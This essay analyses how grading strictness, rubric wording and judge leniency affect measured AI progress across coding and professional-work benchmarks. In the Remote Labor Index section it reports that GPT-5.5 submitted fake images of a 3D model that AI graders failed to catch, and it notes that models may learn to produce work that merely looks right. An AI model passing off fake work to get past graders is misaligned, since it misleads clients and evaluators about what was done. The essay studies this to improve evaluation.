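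Some indirect evidence suggests that newer models are more useful to experienced developers. In a randomised trial in early 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they could use AI. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer data suggest that recent models speed developers up substantially. METR no longer considers the method reliable, because some developers declined to take part or left certain work out of the study, which METR thinks made the measured benefit too small. Speed also depends on how well people and AI work together, so the result doesn't show how often maintainers would accept a model's first attempt.

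FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, comes closer to testing that. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). For every task, the maintainer listed the requirements a patch must meet before they would merge it. Tests check some of these, and a language model judges others, such as readability. Maintainers don't review the patches, so the benchmark applies the standards they wrote down in advance.

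In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's behaviour was the same, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line of those warnings.

The benchmark gives zero to a patch that misses any essential requirement and scores other patches partly on less important aspects of quality. When it came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 51.8% on the full set of tasks but only 13.4% on the hardest 50.

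Latent Space (2026), a newsletter whose team was involved in FrontierCode, describes a large acceleration in results on the benchmark's easiest tier going into December 2025. If that is right, progress towards mergeable code sped up just after METR's data end. But a rise in one benchmark's score doesn't show whether progress looks faster or slower than it would if judged by tests alone.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced stricter requirements and larger tasks. The new version has 43% more essential requirements, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Cognition gives the scores of eight models on both versions:

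| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 0.9 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 1.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 1.3 |

The stronger models' scores fell much less than the weaker models' on version 2.0, which is stricter than version 1.1. In log-odds, the gap between the best and worst scores is about three times as large on version 2.0. If future models improve in the same ways that Claude Opus 5.5 is better than Kimi K3, their scores will rise faster on version 2.0 than on version 1.1.

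That is the opposite of what the March study seemed to show, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The eight models are competitors available at the same time, not successive generations, and Cognition changed the tasks as well as the requirements. A wider spread in scores also doesn't mean the time horizon is growing faster, because success may fall more steeply with task length on the new version too.

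Cognition may already have the data for a better comparison, because FrontierCode checks each patch separately against tests and against the maintainers' other requirements. For models released before and after November 2025, Cognition could calculate how many of each model's patches pass the tests and how many meet every essential requirement on the same tasks.

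## Does progress look slower when outputs must match human work?

Most professional work has no tests to run, so researchers who want a strict criterion usually ask whether the output is as good as a person's. Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech conducted the largest study to apply both lenient and strict criteria of this kind to the same outputs. Workers rated each AI response on a nine-point scale, and an analyst can set the pass mark at any point on it. By most measures, progress was no slower with a high pass mark than with a low one.

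### One rating, three pass marks

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out the tasks on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%, which made up 63% of the database. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of each task and discarded any that needed more than a text answer or relied on missing information. In one five-minute example, a restaurant's till has broken down and someone must write out three bills for a table of five, with a half-price starter split between two of them. In a week-long example, a training specialist designs a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

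The study used 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. For each of 12,078 examples, which covered 6,648 tasks, five of the models wrote a response. The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation and didn't know that AI had written the responses. Mertens and colleagues threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible time estimates and similar problems. The final dataset had 60,845 ratings.

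Each rating reflects how a manager would judge the response. A score of 1 to 3 means the response needs substantial or complete rework, and 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing. A score of 7 or higher means it is usable as it stands. A 7 is minimally sufficient, an 8 is as good as an average worker's response, and a 9 is better.

| Lowest passing score | Responses that pass | Change in log-odds when length rises tenfold | Implied 50% horizon |
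|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (minimally sufficient) | 60% | −0.27 | about 100 hours |
| 8 (average worker) | 49.7% | −0.26 | about 2.6 hours |
| 9 (superior) | 27% | −0.21 | about 0.2 seconds |

The last column is a new calculation from the curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all 41 models together. Raising the pass mark from 7 to 9 lowers the pass rate by 33 percentage points but shortens the horizon by a factor of nearly two million. The 0.2-second figure is too far outside the data to take literally, since the shortest tasks took a little under a minute. When success hardly depends on task length, it takes a very large change in length to bring the predicted pass rate to 50%.

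### Why the doubling times and the failure rates disagree

Mertens and colleagues then estimated growth from the frontier models alone, separately for each pass mark:

| Lowest passing score | Horizon doubling time | Time for the failure rate to halve | Projected success in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.7 months | 2.19–2.76 years | 88–97% |
| 8 | 2.4 months | 2.32–3.1 years | 85–96% |
| 9 | 1.6 months | 3.16–4.51 years | 78–91% |

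The ranges reflect tasks of different lengths. Mertens and colleagues say progress is even faster at higher pass marks. The doubling times support this, but failure rates take longer to halve at higher pass marks, which looks like slower progress.

Both results come from the same curves. The doubling time is the length slope divided by the yearly gain in log-odds, and the slope is about a fifth flatter at a pass mark of 9 than at 7. The flatter slope alone would shorten the doubling time from 2.7 months to 2.1, so the rest of the drop, to 1.6 months, must come from a larger yearly gain. If the frontier models' slopes differ between pass marks by the same proportion as the pooled slopes, the gain is about 0.41 a year at 7 and 0.54 at 9.

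The failure rate falls by a smaller proportion under the strict criterion because it starts much higher. Suppose 60% of responses score at least 7 and 27% score 9, and a year of these gains raises those shares to 69% and 39%. The strict pass rate has risen more, by 12 percentage points against 9. But the lenient failure rate has dropped from 40% to 31%, nearly a quarter of the way to zero, while the strict one has dropped from 73% to 61%, only about a sixth of the way.

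The trend under the strict criterion is faster in log-odds, percentage points and doublings, and slower only in the proportional fall in failures. The log-odds are the best guide to whether a stricter criterion slows the trend, because they don't depend on the starting rate or the length slope. They suggest equal growth, or slightly faster growth at the top of the scale.

The evidence for "slightly faster" is weak. In a simpler comparison, models from 2025 beat older ones on one-minute tasks by 0.356 log-odds at a pass mark of 7, 0.355 at 8 and 0.410 at 9, with standard errors of 0.06 to 0.07. The gains are nearly the same on longer tasks. The gain at 9 is only about 0.05 larger than at 7 or 8, a difference that could easily be chance.

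The source of the improvement seems to matter too. Mertens and colleagues estimated the effects of a model's release date and size separately, calling a model large if it had more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. On a task of median length, 2.75 hours, their estimates imply that a 2025 release date added 0.31 log-odds at a pass mark of 7 and 0.40 at the stricter mark of 9, so newer models gained at least as much under the strict criterion. Large models gained less under it, with size adding 0.27 log-odds at 7 and 0.16 at 9.

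### Flat curves and very short doubling times

The horizon for superior work doubles every 1.6 months, so it grows 180-fold in a year. Over the same year, about one response in eight moves from failing to passing. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates because of contrasts like this.

The flat curve also produces strange horizons at the lenient pass mark. The paper's frontier trend implies that, by August 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours, or nearly eight working months, but an 80% horizon of under five minutes. METR's figures for GPT-5, released that month, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The paper's two horizons would be no use to a manager. It is easier to understand that about 70% of the frontier models' responses to tasks of an hour or two were usable.

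The gap between success rates under the lenient and strict standards narrows as both approach 100%. It was 33 points in the pooled data and falls to between 6 and 10 points in the projections for 2030. These projections extrapolate five quarters of progress over five more years. Mertens and colleagues treat them as an upper bound because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may slow. The projections held up when the study was revised. According to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), the April version projected a success rate of 80–95% for minimally sufficient work by 2029. Another year at the July version's growth rate would raise that to 86–97%, close to the revised projection for 2030.

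### Can a 700-word answer complete a week of work?

When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed the tasks from METR's 2025 paper, the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length, four times as much as in their own data. With METR's steeper slope and the same yearly gain in log-odds, the horizon for minimally sufficient work would double every 9.5 months instead of every 2.7.

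One possible explanation is that the raters estimated human time poorly. Random errors in task length flatten a curve because some tasks that look long are really short, and vice versa. To see how large the errors would have to be, Mertens and colleagues started from METR's slope and added random errors of increasing size to the task lengths in their own data, 1,000 times for each size. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5. With an error that large, a two-hour task would appear to take either 11 hours or 22 minutes, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible.

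They also ruled out some other explanations. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds that almost every model passes, but removing the shortest ones only changed its slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Mixing weak and strong models can flatten a curve, but with few exceptions the curves for single models in the MIT data weren't systematically steeper than the pooled one. The two studies' slopes may differ even more than the comparison suggests, because METR's own slopes for single models are steeper than −1.08. GPT-5's is about −1.9 when converted to the same units.

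Subject matter doesn't seem to explain this either. In computer and mathematical jobs, the closest match to METR's tasks, the slope was −0.29, about the same as overall. Slopes across occupations ranged from −0.39 in personal care to nearly zero in healthcare and several manual trades.

Mertens and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the kind of task, since most of METR's tasks have a definite right answer and theirs are open-ended. Another possibility, which the test of random errors doesn't cover, is that the human time estimates cover more work than the models had to do. A specialist might well need a week to design the leadership programme, with its budget, selection criteria and schedule for three shifts, but the models had to describe one in at most 700 words. If raters estimated the time for the whole job but judged only the written answer, the longest tasks would be much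 easier than their stated length suggests, and the curve would be too flat even without random errors.

The word limit probably had little effect on quality, since 84% of responses had fewer than 600 words. But self-contained text tasks leave out a lot of work that makes long projects hard, such as finding information in files, using other software, and asking a colleague follow-up questions.

The ratings are limited evidence about strictness for two reasons. First, nobody rated any human answers, so "as good as an average worker's" reflects the rater's idea of an average worker, and we don't know how often real workers would have met that standard. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of human code that their projects had already accepted. Second, all three criteria are thresholds on a single score for overall impression, and Samejima's model predicts that results at such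 thresholds will move roughly in parallel. If AI were improving quickly at writing plausible plans but slowly at getting the figures in them right, a single score might not show the difference.

### Side by side with a professional's work

Comparing AI output with real human work removes the first of these problems. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn work they had done into tasks for AI. The tasks take about seven hours on average and often involve spreadsheets, slides or drawings. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with the professional's without being told which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison. They could prefer either one or call it a tie.

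In the first results, on 220 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time. For OpenAI's models, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated cost savings using win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. The win rate rose 26.5 percentage points, or about 1.5 log-odds, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which came out 15 months later.

Because the experts can declare a tie, success can be defined strictly, as a win, or leniently, as a win or a tie. The difference between the two rates' growth in percentage points equals the growth in ties, so a few ties can decide which appears to grow faster. Suppose the rates above counted only wins. If 5% of comparisons had been ties for both models, the lenient rate would have risen from 17.5% to 44%, the same rise in percentage points as the strict rate but a smaller one in log-odds (1.3). If ties had instead risen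 from 2% to 10%, the lenient rate would have gained 1.7 log-odds, more than the strict rate. Ties are also likely to rise and then fall as AI improves, since it may first match a professional's work and later beat it. The lenient rate would therefore tend to grow faster at first, with the strict rate catching up later.

The study better illustrates how much the level of success depends on the criterion. Patwardhan and colleagues took the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad its work was. About 29% of these ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's, and in 23% of cases the second expert preferred GPT-5's version. Together, these figures imply that about 82% of GPT-5's outputs were fit for use, while only 39% won. This gap of two log-odds on the same outputs is somewhat larger than the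 gap between scores of 7 and 9 in the MIT study. A similar check on GPT-4o's losses would have shown whether the gap was growing.

Prompting alone also closed some of the gap. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, such as black squares in more than half of its PDF files. A prompt telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five points. That is about three months of progress at the pace between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

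Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a win rate needn't reach a ceiling, because stronger models could eventually replace the human as the opponent. This would keep the benchmark useful, but its trend line would combine results from two different criteria.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a harsher test, using 240 freelance projects that people had been paid for or had at least priced, including animations, floor plans, product designs and video games. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. A project counts as automated only if a majority judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's.

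In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic. Nearly 18% of deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index's July update, gives the next steps, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives the score from November:

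| Date | Best agent | Projects automated | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | −3.7 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% | −3.1 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | −1.7 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | −0.4 |

The total rise is 38.8 percentage points, or 3.3 log-odds. Nearly two thirds of the percentage-point rise came in the last four months. But log-odds rose by 1.5 in the step to July and 1.3 in the step to November, so on that scale the last step was slightly smaller than the one before it, though it took less time. The share of projects that fail has dropped from 97.5% to 58.7%, a relative fall of about 40%.

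The starting rate of 2.5% is uncertain because it represents only six of 240 projects. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 5%, and that uncertainty alone means the rise could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.1 log-odds.

The agents' tools and budgets improved as well. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety, which built the index with the data company Scale AI, gave each agent a second AI that played a demanding client, checked the work against the brief and sent it back for correction. Agents had 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. US export controls cut that model's evaluation short after 218 projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. In November, Anthropic listed scores of 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 21.3% for Opus 5.5, so Fable 5.2 roughly doubled the best score among its predecessors.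 The 3.3 log-odds therefore measure models, tools and budgets together, which is reasonable for a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do but doesn't show how fast the models alone improved.

In an experiment in the July update, the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with AI graders that it had calibrated on older models. According to 新智元, these graders ranked the new models in roughly the right order but scored them too leniently, overstating GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the model itself could tell.

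If the AI graders rated Manus the same as people did, their grades would show a gain of 2.3 log-odds from Manus to Opus 4.8, compared with 1.3 in the human grades. On that assumption, progress was much slower under the more careful human grading, which is the opposite of the MIT result. Both findings make sense if there are two ways to grade more strictly. Raising the pass mark on the same scale needn't slow the trend, but looking for faults that a lenient grader can't see may slow it if newer models get better at producing work that looks right.

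Time horizons aren't useful for these projects because, according to 新智元, how long a project took a person didn't predict how hard it was for AI.

### When almost nothing passes

Before 2026, Remote Labor Index scores revealed little about growth because every agent was near the bottom. Mazeika and colleagues had foreseen this and also asked evaluators which of two AI deliverables came closer to completing the project. By October 2025, newer models were already generally doing better than older ones on this more forgiving measure, even though all of them failed at least 97% of the time on the strict one. A forecaster extrapolating the strict score at that point would have had six successes to work with.

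The evaluators' 94.4% agreement is also less impressive because the pass rate was so low. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Judging is harder now that two in five projects succeed, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a rubric. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. In February, an Epoch researcher had tried to automate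 his own job, and AI failed every task. Growth can't be measured on a criterion that no model meets, but the experience of the Remote Labor Index suggests that this shouldn't be read as a lack of progress.

### Why the benchmarks can't be ranked by strictness

Put next to each other, the growth rates seem to show that progress is fastest where the standard is highest:

| Data | What counts as success | Gain in log-odds a year |
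|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Usable without edits | 0.41 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Better than an average worker | about 0.54 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Beats a professional's work | about 1.2 |
| Mazeika and colleagues, with later results | At least as good as a freelancer's work | about 3 |

Only the first two rows use the same outputs, and they differ from each other much less than the other rows do. The data in the first three rows end with models from August 2025, and nearly all the growth in the last row came after that. The MIT models wrote a single text answer, while the freelance agents could work for a day, inspect their own files and correct them.

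Noisy grading can also make progress look slower. Suppose a model's true success rate rises from 50% to 90%, a gain of 2.2 log-odds, but 40% of the ratings are no better than a coin toss. The measured rate then rises from 50% to 74%, a gain of just over 1. The MIT study relied on one person's rating of each response, and experts on GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time. Such noise could explain some of the difference between these studies and the Remote Labor Index.

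Success rates on large projects also rise faster on the log-odds scale because many parts have to be right at once. If an agent completes each of ten independent parts of a hypothetical project 70% of the time, it delivers the whole project in 2.8% of attempts. If its success rate on each part rises to 92%, it delivers the whole project in 43% of attempts. That is a rise of 3.3 log-odds for the whole project, but only 1.6 for each part. The first and last scores on the Remote Labor Index are very close to 2.8% and 43%, and the rise between them is also 3.3 log-odds.

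A fair test would apply different standards to the same projects. The index's evaluators already distinguish work that is as good as the freelancer's from work that is better, but the headline score combines the two. Separate totals for each release would show whether better work is increasing more slowly than equally good work, with the same agents, budgets and evaluators for both standards.

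## How much do rubric wording and grader severity alter scores and trends?

When no program can check a piece of work, a person or a language model usually scores it against a rubric, a written list of requirements or quality grades. Scoring can become stricter in four ways. The rubric can list more requirements, work can have to meet all of them to pass instead of earning partial credit, the minimum passing grade can rise, or the grader can judge each requirement more harshly. The strictness of scoring affects both how good AI looks and how fast it seems to improve.

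### Ten requirements and one rate of improvement

Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one 70% of the time, independently of the others. A new model comes out every year, and its log-odds of meeting each requirement are 1 higher than the previous model's. The table shows the scores of the same four models under five scoring rules.

| Scoring rule (all illustrative) | Oldest model | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
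|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit: average share of requirements met | 70% | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| Pass if at least 8 of 10 are met | 38% | 85% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Pass if all 10 are met | 3% | 23% | 57% | 81% |
| Pass if all 20 are met, on a list twice as long | 0.1% | 5% | 32% | 66% |
| Pass if all 10 are met, with a harsher grader | 0.04% | 3% | 23% | 57% |

Partial credit rises by 16 percentage points in the first year and 8 in the second, so progress seems to be levelling off. Over the same two years, the share of tasks with all ten requirements met rises by 20 points and then 34, which looks like acceleration. The two measures still differ when converted to log-odds. The log-odds of meeting all ten requirements rise by 2.3, 1.5 and 1.2 in three successive years, although the log-odds of meeting each requirement rise by exactly 1 every year.

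The harsher grader lowers the log-odds of meeting each requirement by 1, which cancels exactly one year of progress, so each score in the last row equals the all-ten score from a year earlier. Doubling the number of requirements also delays scores, by about eight months.

All four pass rules would give the same growth in time horizons if short and long tasks had equally long lists of requirements, as in the earlier example of a maintainer with five. In practice, longer tasks probably have longer lists. If the number of requirements is proportional to task length and they get no harder, partial credit gives no horizon, since a model that meets 70% of ten requirements also meets 70% of a thousand. An all-or-nothing rule still gives a horizon, which grows from tasks with about 2 requirements to tasks with 5, 12 and 33.

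### The same agents scored both ways

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForgeBench*, scored eight models both loosely and strictly on 842 tasks from fields such as software, business and design. They built each task from an agent skill, a set of instructions for a particular kind of job. Completion checklists cover the finished files, and process checklists cover how the agent worked, such as whether it verified its results. The loose score is the average share of items met, and the strict score is the share of tasks on which the agent met every item.

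Newer models generally scored higher under both rules:

| What the checklist covers | Loose score, points a month | Strict score, points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, agent given the skill | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| Completion, agent not given the skill | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| Process, agent given the skill | 2.17 | 2.08 |

Strict scores rose faster than loose ones in the first row, more slowly in the second and at about the same speed in the third. None of these differences is strong evidence that strictness affects the trend. With eight models and the correlation Li and colleagues report, the 95% interval for the 1.82-point slope runs from about −1 to 4.7. The models also come from six companies and include both flagships and cheaper versions, so release date is confounded with size and developer.

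The scores themselves are more informative than the slopes. If agents failed each item independently, the strict score would equal the loose score raised to the power of the number of items, which is eight for a typical completion checklist. In the published results for agents with the skill, the power is between 5.8 and 7.3 for every model. It is below eight partly because some lists are shorter and failures tend to cluster in the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst, both have a power of 5.8. Roughly the same conversion from loose to strict scores works for strong and weak models, as we'd expect if all-or-nothing scoring changed the level of success but not the underlying rate of improvement. Gemini 3.6 Flash is the largest exception, with a strict score well below what this conversion would predict.

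The scoring rule also explains most of a difference that Li and colleagues attribute to the models' abilities. Giving agents the skill raised strict completion by 19.2 points for Opus 4.8 but only 5.8 for Haiku 4.5, which they take as a sign that stronger models make far better use of instructions. But both models' loose scores rose by almost the same amount, 5.9 and 5.7 points. The same arithmetic, raising the loose scores to the sixth power, turns those gains into about 14 and 5 points.

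The weaker model's pass rate fell more on tasks with longer lists of requirements. Opus 4.8 met every item on 48% of tasks with up to five items and 41% of tasks with ten or more, while Haiku 4.5 fell from 26% to 6.5%. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding requirements. But FrontierCode 2.0, which has longer lists, showed the same pattern.

Partial credit can also reward work that fails. *scBench-Long* (2026) reports 1,068 agent runs on long biology analyses with a definite right answer. All but two runs earned some credit on a rubric, but only 125, or 11.7%, reached the right answer. Even among the tenth of runs with the highest rubric scores, fewer than half reached it. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash was among the best models at reaching checkable answers but scored only 46.5% on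 the rubric, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Partial-credit scores may therefore rise because agents get better at working the way the rubric's author expected, without a matching rise in correct results.

### Rewriting the rubric

Moderate changes to a rubric seem to have little effect on trends. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used four versions of a rubric to score the same conversations by nine OpenAI models. The rubric measures how well a model supports people in emotional difficulty, with a ten-point scale for each of several qualities. The gap between the best and worst model stayed between 3.58 and 3.97 points, and the large improvement that came with GPT-4.1 was 2.34 points in the first version and 2.51 in a later one. A small decline at GPT-4o grew from 0.17 to 0.30 points. Their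 method for choosing the rubric's qualities adds or drops them but never rewords them, so the comparison tests the choice of qualities more than the strictness of the grader.

An average over many qualities can also hide a large change in one. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for holding back advice when someone only wants to be heard fell by 2.44 points, while the overall average fell by 0.32. If a response had to show this restraint to pass, GPT-5 would have looked clearly worse than GPT-4.1.

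In a separate experiment on role-play, Huang and colleagues replaced vague criteria with things a grader can count, such as the number of concrete proposals in a response. The average gap between Kimi K2 and its successor Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.3 points to 3.0, but the scale also changed from 1–5 to 1–10. They divided each gap by the top mark and reported a rise from 26% to 30% of the scale. Dividing by the range between the lowest and highest marks instead gives about a third in both cases, so the new wording barely increased the measured progress.

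A stricter rubric also does little if the grader doesn't follow it. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five AI models wrote proofs for 272 university mathematics problems. Experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven language models marked the same proofs under two rubrics. One rubric allowed steps that a specialist would find obvious, while the stricter one penalised proofs that relied on advanced theorems without deriving them. Under the stricter rubric, the language models' average mark fell only from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and from 0.883 to 0.866 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

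Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that model judges largely ignore added constraints, because the correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's marks and the experts' barely changed under the stricter rubric, from 0.69 to 0.67. This is weak support, since the experts used only the more permissive rubric and a judge that followed the stricter one might well have disagreed with them more. The small drop in marks is better evidence, but without expert marks under the stricter rubric, nobody can say how big the drop should have been.

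### How lenient judges flatten a trend

The same study shows why a judge can have roughly the right pass rate and still misreport growth. Counting marks of 0.9 or more as passes, the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to them, at 72.2%, but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. If its error rates stay constant, its measured pass rate is:

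measured pass rate = 0.877 × true pass rate + 0.396 × (1 − true pass rate)

When the true pass rate rises by 20 points, the measured rate rises by 20 × (0.877 − 0.396), or about 10. With GPT-5.2 Pro as the judge, the measured rise would be 11 points. With Llama 4 Maverick, which passed about three quarters of the flawed proofs, it would be fewer than 5. Constant leniency therefore makes progress look slower in percentage points. Leniency can make progress look faster if the judge's error rate rises with each release, as may have happened with the AI graders of the Remote Labor Index.

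Leniency also varied by subject. Llama 4 Maverick marked combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did, while Grok 4 marked complex analysis proofs 0.15 lower. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore alter a model judge's leniency even if the judge stayed the same.

Model judges are far more reliable when they have an official answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade all the answers. Differences among the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, while differences among the judges explained 0.2%. More expensive judges gave nearly the same marks as cheaper ones.

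Lin then removed parts of the rubric on 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer left reliability unchanged. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 7.4% of full marks, made the judges agree much less, and narrowed the score differences between answers. On the questions that a judge can check only against the official answer, the spread of scores fell to about a third of its previous size, which would make a real improvement between two models look about a third as large. No human marked any of these answers, so the high reliability shows consistency rather than agreement with an examiner. It was also measured on short exam answers, whereas a week-long project rarely comes with an official solution.

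Better wording may help in such cases. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, had a language model repeatedly revise a rubric by comparing a judge's verdicts with the true outcomes of agent runs. On customer-service tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed runs with the revised rubric, against 17.3% with a generic one. The difference is only three runs, and the judge was a small model, so this is weak evidence. Huang and colleagues have a stronger result on agreement between judges. For the 20 scores that judges disputed most, rewriting the criteria as things to count reduced the standard deviation between two strong judges from 0.39 points to 0.06. A weak judge's scores stayed about as erratic as before.

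### When the grader changes between models

All-or-nothing scoring magnifies differences between graders, because a single harsher verdict fails the whole task. Li and colleagues rescored three models' work on 50 tasks, replacing their usual judge, GPT-5.5, with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The completion scores of agents with the skill changed as follows:

| Model | Loose, GPT-5.5 | Loose, Sonnet 5.5 | Strict, GPT-5.5 | Strict, Sonnet 5.5 |
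|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 78.0% | 52% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 79.0% | 73.4% | 42% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 66.2% | 20% | 8% |

Both judges rank the models in the same order, so either would do for a comparison at one point in time. But switching judges partway through a series can reverse the ranking. If someone had graded GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with Sonnet 5.5, the better model would have scored 30% and the weaker one 42%.

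Even when one judge scores every model, the measured improvement depends on which judge it is. When Huang and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 on restraint in giving advice, Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.42 points higher with itself as the judge, 1.00 higher with GPT-5.4 and 0.38 higher with GLM-5. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, scores fell by 0.40 points with the Sonnet judge and 0.56 with GPT-5.4, but hardly changed with GLM-5. Repeating the scoring with the same judge wouldn't have revealed these disagreements. In a subset of conversations that five judges scored, repeated scores from one judge differed by about 0.1 points, while scores from different judges differed by about 1.4.

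Human graders have the same problem. *Reliability of AI Agents* describes a company whose reviewers scored 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored every recording until late May, when a second joined and took about half from then on. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower. Over the whole period, the raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. Adjusted for who did the scoring, it rose by 0.102 a month, and the first reviewer's scores alone rose by 0.124. The second reviewer's stricter scoring had lowered the raw average by roughly as much as the agent's improvement had raised it.

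A single correction for severity wouldn't have been enough, because the gap between the two reviewers varied by criterion. The new reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher on delays in the agent's replies but only 0.13 harsher on conversation structure, and reported fewer critical failures than the first reviewer. The two mostly agreed on events, such as whether the video froze, and disagreed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. The simplest many-facet Rasch model can't represent these differences because it assigns each grader one severity.

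### Drift and how to detect it

A grader's standards can also drift over time. People who see better work every month may come to expect more, and a company may update a model judge without renaming it. In the earlier illustration, log-odds of success rise by 1.8 a year and the horizon doubles every four months. If graders become harsher by 0.3 log-odds a year, the measured doubling time is 4.8 months, and if they become more lenient by the same amount, it is 3.4 months. Near a 50% success rate, that drift changes scores by only about 7 percentage points a year. Drift matters much more where progress is slow. Workers' ratings of text tasks on the nine-point scale implied a gain of about 0.41 log-odds a year, and graders becoming harsher by 0.3 a year would hide nearly three quarters of it.

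One safeguard is to have graders mark the same anchor outputs in every round, so that any change in those marks must come from the graders. Lin used blank answer sheets, which received zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. Such extreme anchors catch a broken grader but can miss a change in standards. When Lin had the judges grade without the official answers for reference, marks for the models' answers rose, while the mark for the official answers fell slightly, to 95.7%. Anchors near the pass mark would be more sensitive, because a small change in severity there alters the verdict.

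A more direct test for drift is to have graders rescore a random sample of old outputs, mixed in with new ones, with nothing to show which model produced each output or when. Suppose they rescore 100 old outputs, and 15 change from a pass to a fail while 5 change the other way. The pass rate has dropped by 10 points with a standard error of about 4.5, which is reasonable evidence that the graders have become harsher. Comparing two separate samples of 100 would give a standard error of about 7 points at a 50% pass rate, because the samples would also differ in the quality of the work.

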